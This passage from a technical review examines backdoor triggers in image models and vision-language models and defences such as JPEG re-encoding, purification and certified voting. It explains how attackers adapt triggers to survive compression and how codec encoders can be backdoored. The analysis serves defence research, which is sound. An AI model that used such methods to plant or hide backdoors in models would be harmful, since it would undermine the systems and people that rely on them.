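The attack's success rate stayed above 50% in every case after JPEG compression. Prodhan and colleagues do not give the quality factor, so stronger compression might have worked better. Blurring worked much better than JPEG for LLaVA, reducing the attack's success rate to below 10%, but worse than JPEG for InstructBLIP.

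They also limited the trigger to one range of frequencies at a time. With only low frequencies, it worked on 50% to 56% of images, compared with at most 4% for middle or high frequencies. The low-frequency rates are close to those after JPEG, which is consistent with JPEG removing the finer part of the trigger and leaving the coarser part. But the test does not prove that the models respond specifically to low frequencies, because the low-frequency trigger also changed the pixels six to eight times as much as the others did. Photographs have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies, so mixing in the same share of another picture changes the pixels more there.

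### What re-encoding costs, and what purification offers

A defence must also leave harmless images recognisable. The *Checkerboard* experiments measured clean accuracy at each quality for models with the fine-pattern backdoor.

| Test set | No JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 85 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.9% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 69.4% | 68.0% |

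At quality 75, re-encoding lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on the small CIFAR-10 images but only half a point on ImageNet-100. Objects in larger photographs span many blocks, so a model can probably recognise them without some of the fine detail. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore overstate the loss for ordinary photographs. The loss also depends on the task, and at quality 50 it was higher for the small traffic signs in Li, Chen and Chen's study.

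Two purification methods from 2026 are designed to remove a wider range of triggers and then repair the image. They work on incoming images and need neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) first runs an image through a model that recognises its contents and produces a list of tags and a more detailed numerical description. SemPurify then blurs the image to disrupt any trigger, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, uses the tags and description to restore the lost detail. In one example, a small patch caused a classifier to label a church as a dog, but the tags still included "church", "tower" and "sky", so they guided the restoration towards a church.

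*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method that repaints only the suspicious parts of an image. TRIM uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions and excludes any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these probably show the main object or the background. It paints over each remaining region in turn and reruns the classifier. If the classification changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions of the original image together. It also keeps a record of the regions it has examined, which saves time when similar ones appear in later images.

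Both groups tested patches (BadNets), patterns blended into the whole image (Blended) and patches designed to survive physical changes such as shifts or rotations (Physical). The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after purification and the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Attack | SemPurify, success | SemPurify, accuracy lost | TRIM, success | TRIM, accuracy lost |
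|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9% | 1.8 | 3.3% | 4.1 |
| Blended | 1.2% | 1.5 | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| Physical | 0.1% | 3.8 | 4.7% | 9.2 |

SemPurify has the better numbers, but the two groups used different networks, patch sizes and poisoning rates. These differences greatly affected their results for older defences. For example, both groups tested ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image and pads its edges, against the physical attack. The attack succeeded 91.1% of the time in the SemPurify experiments and 10.1% in the TRIM experiments. A gap of a few points between SemPurify and TRIM is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

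Neither group compared its defence with JPEG. The 2022 results suggest that purification has the greatest advantage against visible patches, since the logo survived JPEG on most images. Against faint, fine patterns, JPEG may do just as well with much less computation. SemPurify took about half a second per 256×256 image on a powerful graphics processor and used 5.8 gigabytes of its memory. Each repainting took almost six seconds in TRIM's high-quality version, but a fiftieth of a second with a simpler method.

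A low attack success rate does not guarantee that the model recognises the purified image. The SemPurify paper therefore also reports the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly after purification. On CIFAR-10 this averaged 85.0%, close to the 86.3% for clean images purified the same way. Traffic signs were harder, with clean accuracy on GTSRB falling from 98.1% to 81.6% in the WaNet attack experiment, a much larger loss than JPEG caused in the experiments above.

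TRIM was least effective against input-aware triggers, which change from image to image and still worked 16.3% of the time. Compression marks could also be hard for TRIM to remove because they cover the entire picture, and TRIM repaints only one region. SemPurify's blurring and restoration might remove them, but neither paper tested a compression trigger.

Purification also requires more trust than JPEG. SemPurify assumes that nobody has tampered with the model that produces the tags, and TRIM relies on ready-made networks to segment and repaint images. If one of these networks contains a backdoor, an attacker can use the defence to attack the system.

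### When the encoder has a backdoor

Defenders who re-encode images with a learned codec face the same problem. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023), Yu, Wang and colleagues put backdoors in two such codecs. Developers train a learned codec's encoder and decoder networks together to minimise R(x) + λ · D(x), where R is the file size of the compressed image x, D is the difference between x and its reconstruction, and λ sets how much D counts relative to R.

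Data poisoning is difficult here, because each training image is its own correct answer and there is no label to falsify. Instead, the attacker takes a finished codec and retrains only its encoder, using public images. At the same time, the attacker trains a second network, T, which adds the trigger by changing DCT coefficients. The change is practically invisible, typically little more than one brightness level per pixel. To make triggered images produce enormous files, the attacker minimises

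L = R(x) + λ · max(D(x), D(T(x))) − β · R(T(x))

The first term keeps the files of ordinary images small. The second keeps both the ordinary and triggered images accurate, and the last, weighted by β, rewards larger files for triggered images. With other loss functions, the attacker can make the codec ruin the image or mislead a model that analyses it afterwards.

Yu and colleagues trained one encoder to respond to four triggers. The table shows its performance on 24 standard test photographs. A higher PSNR means a more accurate picture.

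| Codec | Image | PSNR | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 31.1 dB | 0.27 |
| With backdoors | ordinary | 30.9 dB | 0.26 |
| With backdoors | file-size trigger | 31.1 dB | 9.05 |
| With backdoors | picture-quality trigger | 5.0 dB | 0.22 |

On ordinary images, the altered codec was almost as accurate as the original and produced slightly smaller files, so a normal quality test would not raise suspicion. The first trigger made the files about 35 times as large, and the second destroyed the picture. The other two targeted a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of a street scene. One made it label 78% of car pixels as road, and the other 95% of vegetation pixels as buildings.

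The segmentation model had no backdoor of its own, and the attackers had not used it to train the encoder. Re-encoding with a tampered codec can therefore introduce a backdoor into a system that had none, which is worse for a defence than failing to remove a trigger.

Filtering images before they reach the codec helps somewhat. In a test on another codec, a mild blur raised the PSNR of images carrying a trigger that degrades picture quality from 3.5 to 20.8 dB, but lowered the PSNR of ordinary images from 31.0 to 28.8 dB. Making the trigger stronger brought back most of the damage.

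In a follow-up paper, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that blurring, added noise and JPEG all weakened the original attack. They then placed the trigger in frequencies that these filters affect less, and added a second round of training in which the encoder is trained on triggered images that have already been filtered. They report that this makes the attack much more resistant. As with the coarser checkerboard, the attacker is adapting to a known defence, so compressing images with ordinary JPEG before they reach a learned encoder is not a reliable safeguard.

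The two studies covered four learned codecs but not JPEG AI, so they do not show how hard it would be to attack in the same way.

The attacker changes only the encoder, so files from the tampered codec open normally in the original decoder, and inspecting the decoder will reveal nothing wrong. A defender also has to check the encoder, for example by comparing its parameters with a copy from the developer. This would reveal a later change, but not a backdoor already in the developer's version. Ordinary JPEG avoids this risk because it has no trained parameters, only a published procedure and quantisation tables that anyone can read.

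## What does the arithmetic of compression guarantee?

Re-encoding provably removes certain triggers from certain images, but no useful codec removes every possible trigger. The guarantees come from how a codec rounds numbers, so they are easiest to state for JPEG. They are weaker in practice than in theory because real software also rounds pixels, blurs colour and varies between versions.

### What "removed" can mean

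Let x be a clean image, T the operation that adds the trigger, R the re-encoding and f the model. The claim that the re-encoding removes the trigger can mean three things.

| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identical images | R(T(x)) = R(x) |
| Same label | f(R(T(x))) = f(R(x)) |
| Nothing learned | a model trained on re-encoded data does not respond to the trigger |

The strongest claim is that an image with the trigger and the same image without it become identical after re-encoding. If they match in every pixel, any deterministic model will give them the same label. If this holds for every image that the attacker might poison or later submit, a model trained on re-encoded data can't learn the trigger, because no sign of it reaches the model. Re-encoding doesn't correct false labels, though, so an attacker who relabels only pictures of red cars could still teach the model to mislabel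 red cars.

The reverse implications do not hold. A model can give two different images the same label, and it can fail to learn a trigger that is still present, for example because the attacker poisoned too few images. A model that has learned no backdoor may also change its answer because the trigger covers something important in the image.

Clean and triggered images can get the same label after re-encoding and still be misclassified. When a customer re-encodes incoming images for Duan and colleagues' backdoored model, the model assigns them all to the target class. A defender should therefore also check that f(R(x)) is the true label.

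The attack success rates above describe the labels that the tested models gave to the tested images. Arithmetic can show that images are identical, regardless of the model.

### Rounding one coefficient

Suppose a DCT coefficient has the value c, the trigger adds d to it, and the codec rounds to multiples of a step q. The change disappears only if

round(c/q) = round((c + d)/q)

With a step of 10, values between −5 and 5 become 0, and values between 5 and 15 become 10. The table shows that the result depends on the starting value as well as the size of the change.

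| c | d | c after rounding | c + d after rounding | Effect on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | erased |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | enlarged to 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | enlarged to 10 |
| −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | erased |

Suppose that c is equally likely to lie anywhere in its rounding interval, and that |d| is no larger than the step q. Adding d changes the rounded value only if c lies within |d| of the next rounding boundary in the direction of d, which has probability |d|/q. The rounded value then changes by a whole step. Rounding therefore erases some changes and enlarges others, but the average shift is q · |d|/q = |d|, in the direction of d.

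Audio engineers use this property on purpose when they add random noise to a signal before rounding it. *Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992) analyses this technique. If the noise is uniform and exactly one rounding step wide, the average error is zero for every input, so a sound much weaker than one step is preserved in the average. In an image, the natural variation of the coefficients can act as this noise. A model that combines many coefficients might then detect a trigger that rounding has erased from most of them.

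Compression is very unlikely to completely remove a trigger that affects many coefficients. With d = 2 and q = 10, each coefficient has an 80% chance of staying unchanged. If a trigger affects 100 of the 1,024 brightness coefficients in a 32×32 image, and they vary independently, the chance that all 100 stay unchanged is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. On average, 20 of them will change.

Zhang and Gao used the rounding condition to design their defence against adversarial examples. They calculated that changing every pixel by at most one grey level moves a coefficient by at most 8. For the frequencies that matter most to the original image, they therefore chose a step of 16, which makes the largest change half a step. Rounding then removes the change if the coefficient starts at a multiple of 16. But a coefficient of 7 rounds to 0, and a change of 4 takes it to 11, which rounds to 16.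 Larger steps make this rarer, but some coefficients will always be close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it.

Some systems replace rounding with a smooth curve, which doesn't completely erase any difference between coefficients. Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, put a trainable JPEG layer in front of a classifier and report better resistance to adversarial attacks. Their curve always rises, so different coefficients always produce different outputs. With a step of 1 and a sharpness setting of 5, coefficients of 0 and 0.1 produce outputs about 0.016 apart, whereas true rounding would turn both into 0.

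### Coefficients near zero

The assumption that rounding errors are evenly spread suits coefficients that vary over many steps. Lipshitz and colleagues warn that it "fails catastrophically" for small or simple signals. It also fails for high-frequency coefficients in photographs, because they are mostly small and JPEG's steps for them are large, and this failure helps the defender against faint triggers.

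In many images, all coefficients except the block average roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

p(c) = (1/2b) · e^(−|c|/b)

Here b is the average absolute value of the coefficient. Lam and Goodman (2000) explain this shape as a mixture of bell curves. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of many pixels, so its values roughly follow a bell curve among blocks with similar contrast. Contrast varies across the image, so the curve is narrow for smooth sky and wide for foliage. Mixing these curves produces the peak at zero and the long tails.

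Adding up the probability next to every rounding boundary gives the chance that a positive change d, up to half a step, alters the rounded value:

P = sinh(d/b) / (2 · sinh(q/2b))

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. For large b this approaches d/q, the result for an even spread. The table uses d = 2 and q = 10 again, and treats the coefficients as independent.

| Average size, b | Chance that one changes | Chance that 100 all stay unchanged | Average shift |
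|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 88% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 0.004% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 17% | 5 in a billion | 1.7 |
| Even spread | 20% | 2 in 10 billion | 2 |

When the coefficients are small compared with the step, the average shift almost disappears as well, so a model can't recover the trigger by averaging. JPEG's largest steps make the effect much stronger. At quality 50, the step for the finest brightness pattern is 99, so with b = 2 and d = 2 the chance of a change is about 2 in 100 billion per coefficient. This fits the experiments in which JPEG nearly eliminated faint, fine-grained triggers.

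The advantage reverses once the change exceeds half a step. With b = 1 and q = 10, adding 6 alters the rounded value 82% of the time, compared with 60% if the values were evenly spread. An attacker who knows the step can make the trigger just strong enough to push a value from zero across the rounding boundary.

These figures are also averages over many blocks. A photograph of a wire fence or a woven fabric can have large high-frequency coefficients, so the table shows what is likely but can't guarantee anything about a particular image.

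A defender can prove that re-encoding removed the trigger from a particular image, even without seeing the clean version. Suppose the trigger can change a coefficient by at most D. If the received coefficient is more than D from every rounding boundary, the clean coefficient must round to the same value. With a step of 10 and D = 2, a received value of 2 passes this test because the clean value was between 0 and 4, and that whole range rounds to 0. A received value of 4 fails because the clean value could have been 6, which rounds to 10. The whole image is proven free of the trigger only if every coefficient in every block passes. For triggers that change each pixel by at most one grey level, D is 8, so no coefficient can pass with a step of 16 or less. With a step of 50, which Zhang and Gao chose for the frequencies where adversarial changes dominate, received values between −17 and 17 would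 pass.

### Marks that provably survive

The same arithmetic can prove that a mark survives compression. *Watermarking and Digital Signature Techniques for Multimedia Authentication and Copyright Protection* (Lin, 2000) describes a hidden watermark meant to survive ordinary JPEG compression but reveal other changes to the picture. The method sets selected coefficients to multiples of a coarse step. Later compression with an equal or smaller step moves each coefficient by at most half the coarse step, so rounding to the nearest coarse multiple restores exactly the values the method set.

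For example, a coefficient set to 48, a multiple of 16, becomes 50 if someone later compresses the image with a step of 10. Rounding 50 to the nearest multiple of 16 recovers 48. Lin stores one bit in each selected coefficient by setting it to an odd or even multiple of the step. With the steps for quality 50, the mark survives any later JPEG compression at quality 50 or above. Lin found the changes invisible in most images when using a version that alters fewer coefficients.

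An attacker could use this construction to make a trigger that survives across a range of quality settings. The theorem rules out "identical images" in that range, but it doesn't show that a model would learn the trigger. Lin's software is given the coefficients to read and the step to use, whereas a classifier would have to learn the pattern from examples.

Lin also proves that JPEG can make two coefficients at the same position in different blocks equal but never reverses their order, however often the image is compressed. For example, coefficients of 23 and 12 become 20 and 10 with a step of 10, and both become 0 with a step of 99. The same holds for their absolute values, because rounding treats positive and negative values alike. This helps explain why the checkerboard of sharper and smoother squares made by Li, Chen and Chen faded only gradually under ordinary JPEG, since compression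 applied evenly across the image can flatten the contrast between squares but can't reverse it.

*Zero-error information hiding capacity of digital images* (Lin and Chang, 2001) estimates how much hidden information an image can carry without errors, given limits on the noise and on how visible the changes may be. The method uses values so far apart that noise within the limit cannot turn one into another. A trigger needs very little of this capacity because it only has to convey whether it is present.

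### Why no codec removes every trigger

A codec in effect sorts images into groups, and all the images in a group produce the same output. A trigger disappears from an image only if the clean and triggered versions belong to the same group. To remove every possible trigger, the codec would have to put all images into one group and return the same picture for every input. Any codec that produces different outputs for two images therefore leaves a difference that could serve as a trigger.

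Even the smallest possible change to an image can sometimes alter the re-encoded output. If a codec gives two images different outputs, one image can be turned into the other by changing one pixel by one level at a time, and the output must change at some step. The image at that step may be very unusual, and a practical trigger has to work on many images, so this argument limits what a defender can prove but doesn't give an attacker a method.

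Some of the differences that remain after compression are part of the picture's content, so a defender can't assume that models will never learn them. For example, an attacker might use a pair of sunglasses as the trigger in photographs of faces, and a good codec would preserve the sunglasses.

A proof of removal therefore has to name a class of triggers. One such class is all changes confined to certain frequencies. A filter that sets the coefficients at those frequencies to zero erases the changes, however strong they are. The *Checkerboard* experiments used such a filter, which stopped the finest pattern but not the coarser one. *Checkerboard* concludes that such defences "mainly exploit the specific frequency choice of the default trigger". Ordinary JPEG doesn't offer even this guarantee, because its quantisation steps normally go no higher than 255, so a strong enough coefficient always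 survives.

The proof must also state what the attacker controls. A proof that covers only small pixel changes may not apply to a trigger that the encoding itself creates, such as the uneven quality used by Li, Chen and Chen.

### Images already compressed at the same setting

JPEG is nearly idempotent, meaning that compressing an image again with the same settings changes almost nothing. This is because the image's coefficients already lie at or near multiples of the quantisation steps. With a step of 10, for example, a coefficient of 40 is divided to give exactly 4, so it comes back as 40.

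Re-encoding therefore removes almost nothing that has already survived the same compression, so running the defence twice won't help much. An attacker who knows the defender's settings can save a triggered image with them, check how much of the trigger is left and strengthen it until enough survives.

Pixel rounding keeps JPEG from being exactly idempotent, but Si and Lyu proved that repeated compression of a greyscale block still leads to a fixed point. Each cycle rounds the coefficients to the nearest multiples of their quantisation steps, then rounds the pixels to the nearest permitted whole numbers. Since each rounding moves to the nearest point, the distance between the rounded pixels and the rounded coefficients never grows. A block has a finite number of possible states, so this distance eventually stops shrinking, and the block then stops changing.

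They also proved that two compressed blocks end at different fixed points if the initial distance between them is more than twice the greatest distance any block travels to its own fixed point. Endless re-encoding therefore can't remove a trigger that changes a block by more than twice that distance.

Yu, Li and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of JPEG Multiple Compression for Digital Forensics*, prove a similar result for a sequence of rounding errors. It holds for almost all orthogonal transforms, a family that includes the DCT. The theorem doesn't rule out the DCT being an exception, so it doesn't settle the case of JPEG on its own, but their experiments show similar behaviour for JPEG.

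Re-encoding leaves detectable traces even at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1 and the coefficients lose very little. *Block Convergence in Repeated Transform Coding* (Lai and Böhme, 2013) presents ways to estimate how many times a greyscale image has been compressed at this quality and which DCT implementation was used. For the same setting, *Towards a Theory of JPEG Block Convergence* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2018) derives the approximate share of blocks that have stopped changing at each stage. Such traces could in principle also serve as a trigger.

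### Pixels, colour and software

Saving a triggered image rounds its pixels, which weakens exact claims about coefficients. If an attacker changes only one coefficient in a block, rounding the 64 pixels to whole numbers slightly alters all 64 coefficients. Each pixel can move by up to half a level, so a coefficient can move by up to 4. A trigger designed for frequencies that a filter deletes may therefore leave a small trace at frequencies the filter keeps. Limits on pixel changes are safer than limits on coefficient changes because they can include the rounding.

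For Lin, too, rounding pixels to whole numbers changed the coefficients from their intended values in about 10% of blocks. Repeating the adjustment fixed this, usually within two rounds, but Lin had no proof that this would always work.

Clipping can cause larger errors. If a trigger adds a wave of ±10 to a bright area with a pixel value of 250, its peaks would reach 260, but the software cuts them off at 255. The flattened wave contains other frequencies and makes the area slightly darker on average. Analysing one coefficient at a time would miss both effects.

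Colour adds another complication because JPEG usually stores it at half the resolution. Si and Lyu argue informally that this doesn't affect their result, but they leave a full treatment of colour to future work. Their argument works if the decoder copies each stored colour value to four pixels and the encoder later averages those four, which returns the same value. Many decoders instead blend neighbouring values to avoid blocky colour. Suppose three neighbouring values in a row are 120, 100 and 120, with identical rows above and below. A common method gives the closer value a weight of three quarters, so the pixels for the middle value become 105. The encoder then averages them and stores 105 instead of 100, even before any DCT rounding. Each further round can blur the colour a little more.

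The JPEG standard does not specify every detail of decoding, so different programs can turn the same file into different pixels. In *Know Your Library*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022) compared 14 versions of libjpeg, including libjpeg-turbo, a faster variant. They decoded 1,000 colour images and counted how many differed in at least one pixel value. The table gives their median differences, converted to brightness levels from 0 to 255. The last two rows show the effect of changing a setting within version 9e.

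| Comparison | Images that differed | Typical difference in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6b or turbo, against 9a–9e | 990 | 0.9 |
| Versions 7–9, against 9a–9e | 267 | 0.01 |
| Standard DCT method, against the fast one | 998 | 1.3 |
| Quality 75, against quality 90 | 998 | 4.6 |

The difference in the first row comes mainly from a new method of enlarging the colour channels, which libjpeg introduced in version 7. A typical difference of 0.9 levels is invisible, but many triggers are also invisible, and some change pixels by about the same amount. With one of the DCT methods, the 14 versions produced six different outputs from the same files.

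Compression also varied by version. In a typical colour image, about 0.1% of the stored coefficients differed between version 6b and versions 7 to 9d. The output of the image library OpenCV matched none of the versions tested.

For greyscale images at default settings, all 14 versions gave identical results when compressing and decompressing, so an exact claim about one version should hold for the others. For colour images, an exact claim has to be specific to the library version, the DCT method and how the software shrinks and enlarges the colour channels. The processor may matter less, since Beneš and colleagues got identical output from libjpeg-turbo on an AMD and an Apple chip, which use different instructions to speed up the calculation.

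## What can tests and certificates establish?

Tests can show how well re-encoding works against the triggers tested. Certificates cover every alteration within a stated limit, including triggers nobody has invented yet, but the published limits are too small to include a typical compression trigger. There appears to be no published certificate for re-encoding itself as a defence against backdoors.

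### Attackers who know about the re-encoding

JPEG is a public standard with free software, so an attacker who suspects that a defender re-encodes images can practise the attack against re-encoding beforehand. A test with off-the-shelf triggers only measures how well attackers do without that preparation.

Early research on adversarial examples showed that attacks can be designed to survive JPEG compression. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation so they could follow gradients through the compression and find changes that survived it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a simpler method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They ran the real defence to get the model's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. This works for JPEG because the compressed image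 is so close to the original.

Backdoor attackers don't need gradients to get past re-encoding, because they choose the trigger before training and can pick one that survives compression. Li, Chen and Chen followed the best recent practice by testing an adapted and an unadapted trigger side by side. The adapted trigger mostly survived re-encoding and the unadapted one mostly failed, so a test with only the unadapted trigger would have made re-encoding look like a good defence.

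A sound test gives the people playing the attacker the defender's exact codec, settings and software. They tune their triggers on one set of images, and the tester measures success on another. The test also needs a run without the defence to confirm that the backdoor formed. In the all-to-all attack on MNIST by Yang and colleagues, 1% poisoning gave a success rate of only 1% with no defence in place. A tester who saw the same 1% after re-encoding the images might have wrongly concluded that re-encoding stopped the attack.

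A model trained on clean data is a useful second comparison because it shows how many triggered images are assigned to the target class through ordinary error. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting the change in clean accuracy and the delay a defence causes. Clean accuracy is essential for re-encoding, since a compression trigger can send harmless images to the target class.

The earlier experiments suggest six things to vary.

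| What to vary | Reason |
|---|---|
| Codec | backdoors carry over from WebP to JPEG more reliably than the other way |
| Quality factor | the ratio of old to new quantisation steps affects which traces survive |
| Software library | versions of libjpeg decode the same colour file differently |
| Images re-encoded: training, incoming or both | re-encoding only incoming images can activate the backdoor |
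| Spatial frequency of the trigger | coarse patterns survive settings that erase fine ones |
| Poisoning rate | a trigger that fails with 20 poisoned images may work with 100 |

Testing three options for each of six factors would give 729 combinations, many of which require training a new model. A defender can reduce the number by fixing the re-encoding step and testing only that version, but still has to vary the attacker's codec, quality, trigger and poisoning rate.

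### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose a tester applies a trigger to 300 randomly chosen images, re-encodes them, and finds that the model assigns none to the target class. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of images, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of images.

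| Images tested, no successes | Success rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success among 300 images would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the trigger, model and kind of image tested, so it does not cover photographs from a different camera. The test provides no evidence about backdoors with other triggers, and using 3 million images instead of 300 would not change that.

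Testing many triggers also makes it more likely that one of the bounds is wrong. To be 95% confident in 20 bounds at once, the tester can split the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. Bounding each rate below 1% then takes about 600 images instead of 300.

Variation between training runs has to be measured separately, because the same poisoned data may produce a backdoor in one run and not in another. If a team trains ten models with different random seeds and none has the backdoor, the share of runs that would produce one could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a backdoor, far more than most backdoor experiments use.

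Clean models also make ordinary mistakes. If a clean model sends 1% of re-encoded images to the target class, the tester must check whether a suspect model's rate is above 1%, rather than above zero. With 300 images per model, a rate of 2% would be hard to distinguish from this baseline, but with 3,000 the difference would usually be clear.

### A low success rate can hide a dormant backdoor

A low attack success rate, even when measured accurately, does not show that the model has lost its backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models repaired with other researchers' methods and trained each for five more rounds on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger. Clean models barely learned the backdoor from so few examples, but the repaired models quickly relearned it. The success rate returned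 to about 82% on average for models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and to about 85% for those repaired with FST, the fine-tuning method that Li, Chen and Chen considered promising against their compression attack.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model, by adding specially calculated changes of up to 16 brightness levels to the images. However, when they fine-tuned a model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, brief retraining did not bring the backdoor back. Such fine-tuning requires knowing the trigger, so it is not a practical defence, but it shows that thorough removal is possible.

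They did not test compression triggers or re-encoding. If a defender re-encodes only incoming images, the backdoor stays in the model, so no such experiment is needed. The experiment would be informative for a model trained on re-encoded images, where faint traces of the trigger may have left a weak backdoor. If such a model learned the trigger from a few examples much faster than a clean model did, that would be a warning sign.

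### Adding noise to the training data

A certificate covers all triggers within a stated limit, not just those that were tested. Li and colleagues warn in their survey of backdoor learning that certified defences generally perform worse in practice than defences that have only been tested, because real attacks often violate the assumptions behind the certificates. These assumptions differ between methods, so it matters what each one limits.

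Randomised smoothing adds random noise to mask small deliberate changes. Researchers first used it against adversarial examples by adding noise to the test image. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to backdoors by adding noise to the training images as well.

The defender makes many copies of the training set, 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image in each copy. A separate model learns from each copy. For a test image, the 1,000 models vote, and the defender calculates a lower bound p_A on the probability of a vote for the winning class and an upper bound p_B for the runner-up. The winning class would have been the same without the trigger in the training images if

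√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here δᵢ is the attacker's change to training image i. Its size ‖δᵢ‖, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which run from 0 to 1. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

The proof works because, if the trigger is small compared with the noise, a noisy training set with the trigger looks much like one without it. No training method can then produce very different results from the two, so the trigger can't overturn a clear majority.

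The left side of the formula adds up the changes to all poisoned images, so the permitted trigger size is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. With σ = 0.2 and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 0.26 for one poisoned image, 0.08 for ten and 0.04 for 50.

Weber and colleagues tested three triggers of size 0.1: one altered pixel, four altered pixels, and a faint pattern across the image. The table covers only test images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model.

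| Test set | Correct with RAB | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 30–39% | 9–16% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was about 57% with the noise and 60% without it. Both figures are low because the researchers fine-tuned their models on only 0.1% of the training images.

A trigger of size 0.1 is very faint. In a 32×32 colour image, that limit lets an attacker change at most 650 of the 3,072 colour values by one level each. The certificate also does not cover damage caused by false labels alone, because it compares the model with one trained on clean images with the same labels.

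In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) offered a guarantee that covered changes to labels as well as pixels, and they counted the changes instead of measuring their size. They randomly altered pixels and labels in the training set, and pixels in the test image, keeping each value with a probability of 90%. They trained 10,000 small classifiers on black-and-white pictures of the digits 1 and 7, with only 100 training images. For 36% of test images, they could guarantee a correct answer if the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels in total.

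Even the simplest dirty-label backdoor needs three changes: a pixel in one training image, that image's label, and a pixel in the test image. The researchers conclude that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

### Voting among separately trained models

Voting can also work without noise if each model is trained on different images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) sorts the training images into groups using a number calculated from each image, such as the sum of its pixel values. It trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting an image affects only one group, so it can change only one vote.

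Suppose 150 models vote for "stop sign" and 70 for the runner-up. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the leader and give it to the rival, which narrows the gap of 80 by two. The result therefore withstands

(150 − 70) / 2 = 40

additions or deletions, or 39 if the rival class wins ties. Altering an image counts as a deletion followed by an addition, because the new pixel values may put it in a different group. The vote therefore withstands about 40 added images but only about 20 re-encoded ones.

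This certificate allows any amount of change to each image, unlike one based on smoothing. The attacker may compress an image severely, relabel it or replace it. The certificate therefore suits compression triggers, which change every pixel a little.

The guarantee is that the model classifies a test image as it would have without the poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data. It is reasonable to assume that moderate JPEG compression doesn't, and this is easy to test. The assumption is less safe at very low quality, which causes mistakes even without poisoning.

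The published limits are small, however. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine additions or deletions, which means four altered images. The figure was 20 on GTSRB, or ten altered images, and over 500 additions or deletions on MNIST.

At 0.1% poisoning, Yang and colleagues' attack altered about 50 CIFAR-10 images, which count as 100 changes. For a prediction to withstand that many changes, the winning class would need a lead of 200 votes. With 250 models, at least 225 would have to agree. Each would have been trained on only about 200 images, or 20 per class, so few CIFAR-10 images would produce such agreement.

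The attack might still fail. If the 50 poisoned images fell into the groups at random, about 205 of the 250 models would be trained on none of them. The certificate must hold even in the worst case, in which each poisoned image corrupts a different model.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting among models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. Larger guarantees would then depend mainly on models that need fewer examples.

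*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantees by analysing each model in the ensemble instead of assuming that one bad example can always flip its vote. Its guarantees cover only false labels, so they don't apply to an attacker who also alters images.

### Combining the two methods

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines guarantees for training with guarantees for the test image. It uses a method from differential privacy, which measures how much one person's data can influence a result. Privacy researchers have long used this method to add up the effects of several random steps, and it also works for a random training procedure followed by noise on the test image.

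With voting, the result is fairly simple. If the attacker makes R changes to the training data and there are N models, at most a share R/N of the models is corrupted. In the worst case, those all vote for the wrong class, so the others must supply a majority even after the attacker has altered the test image. With two classes and a share p of the votes for the winner, the condition is

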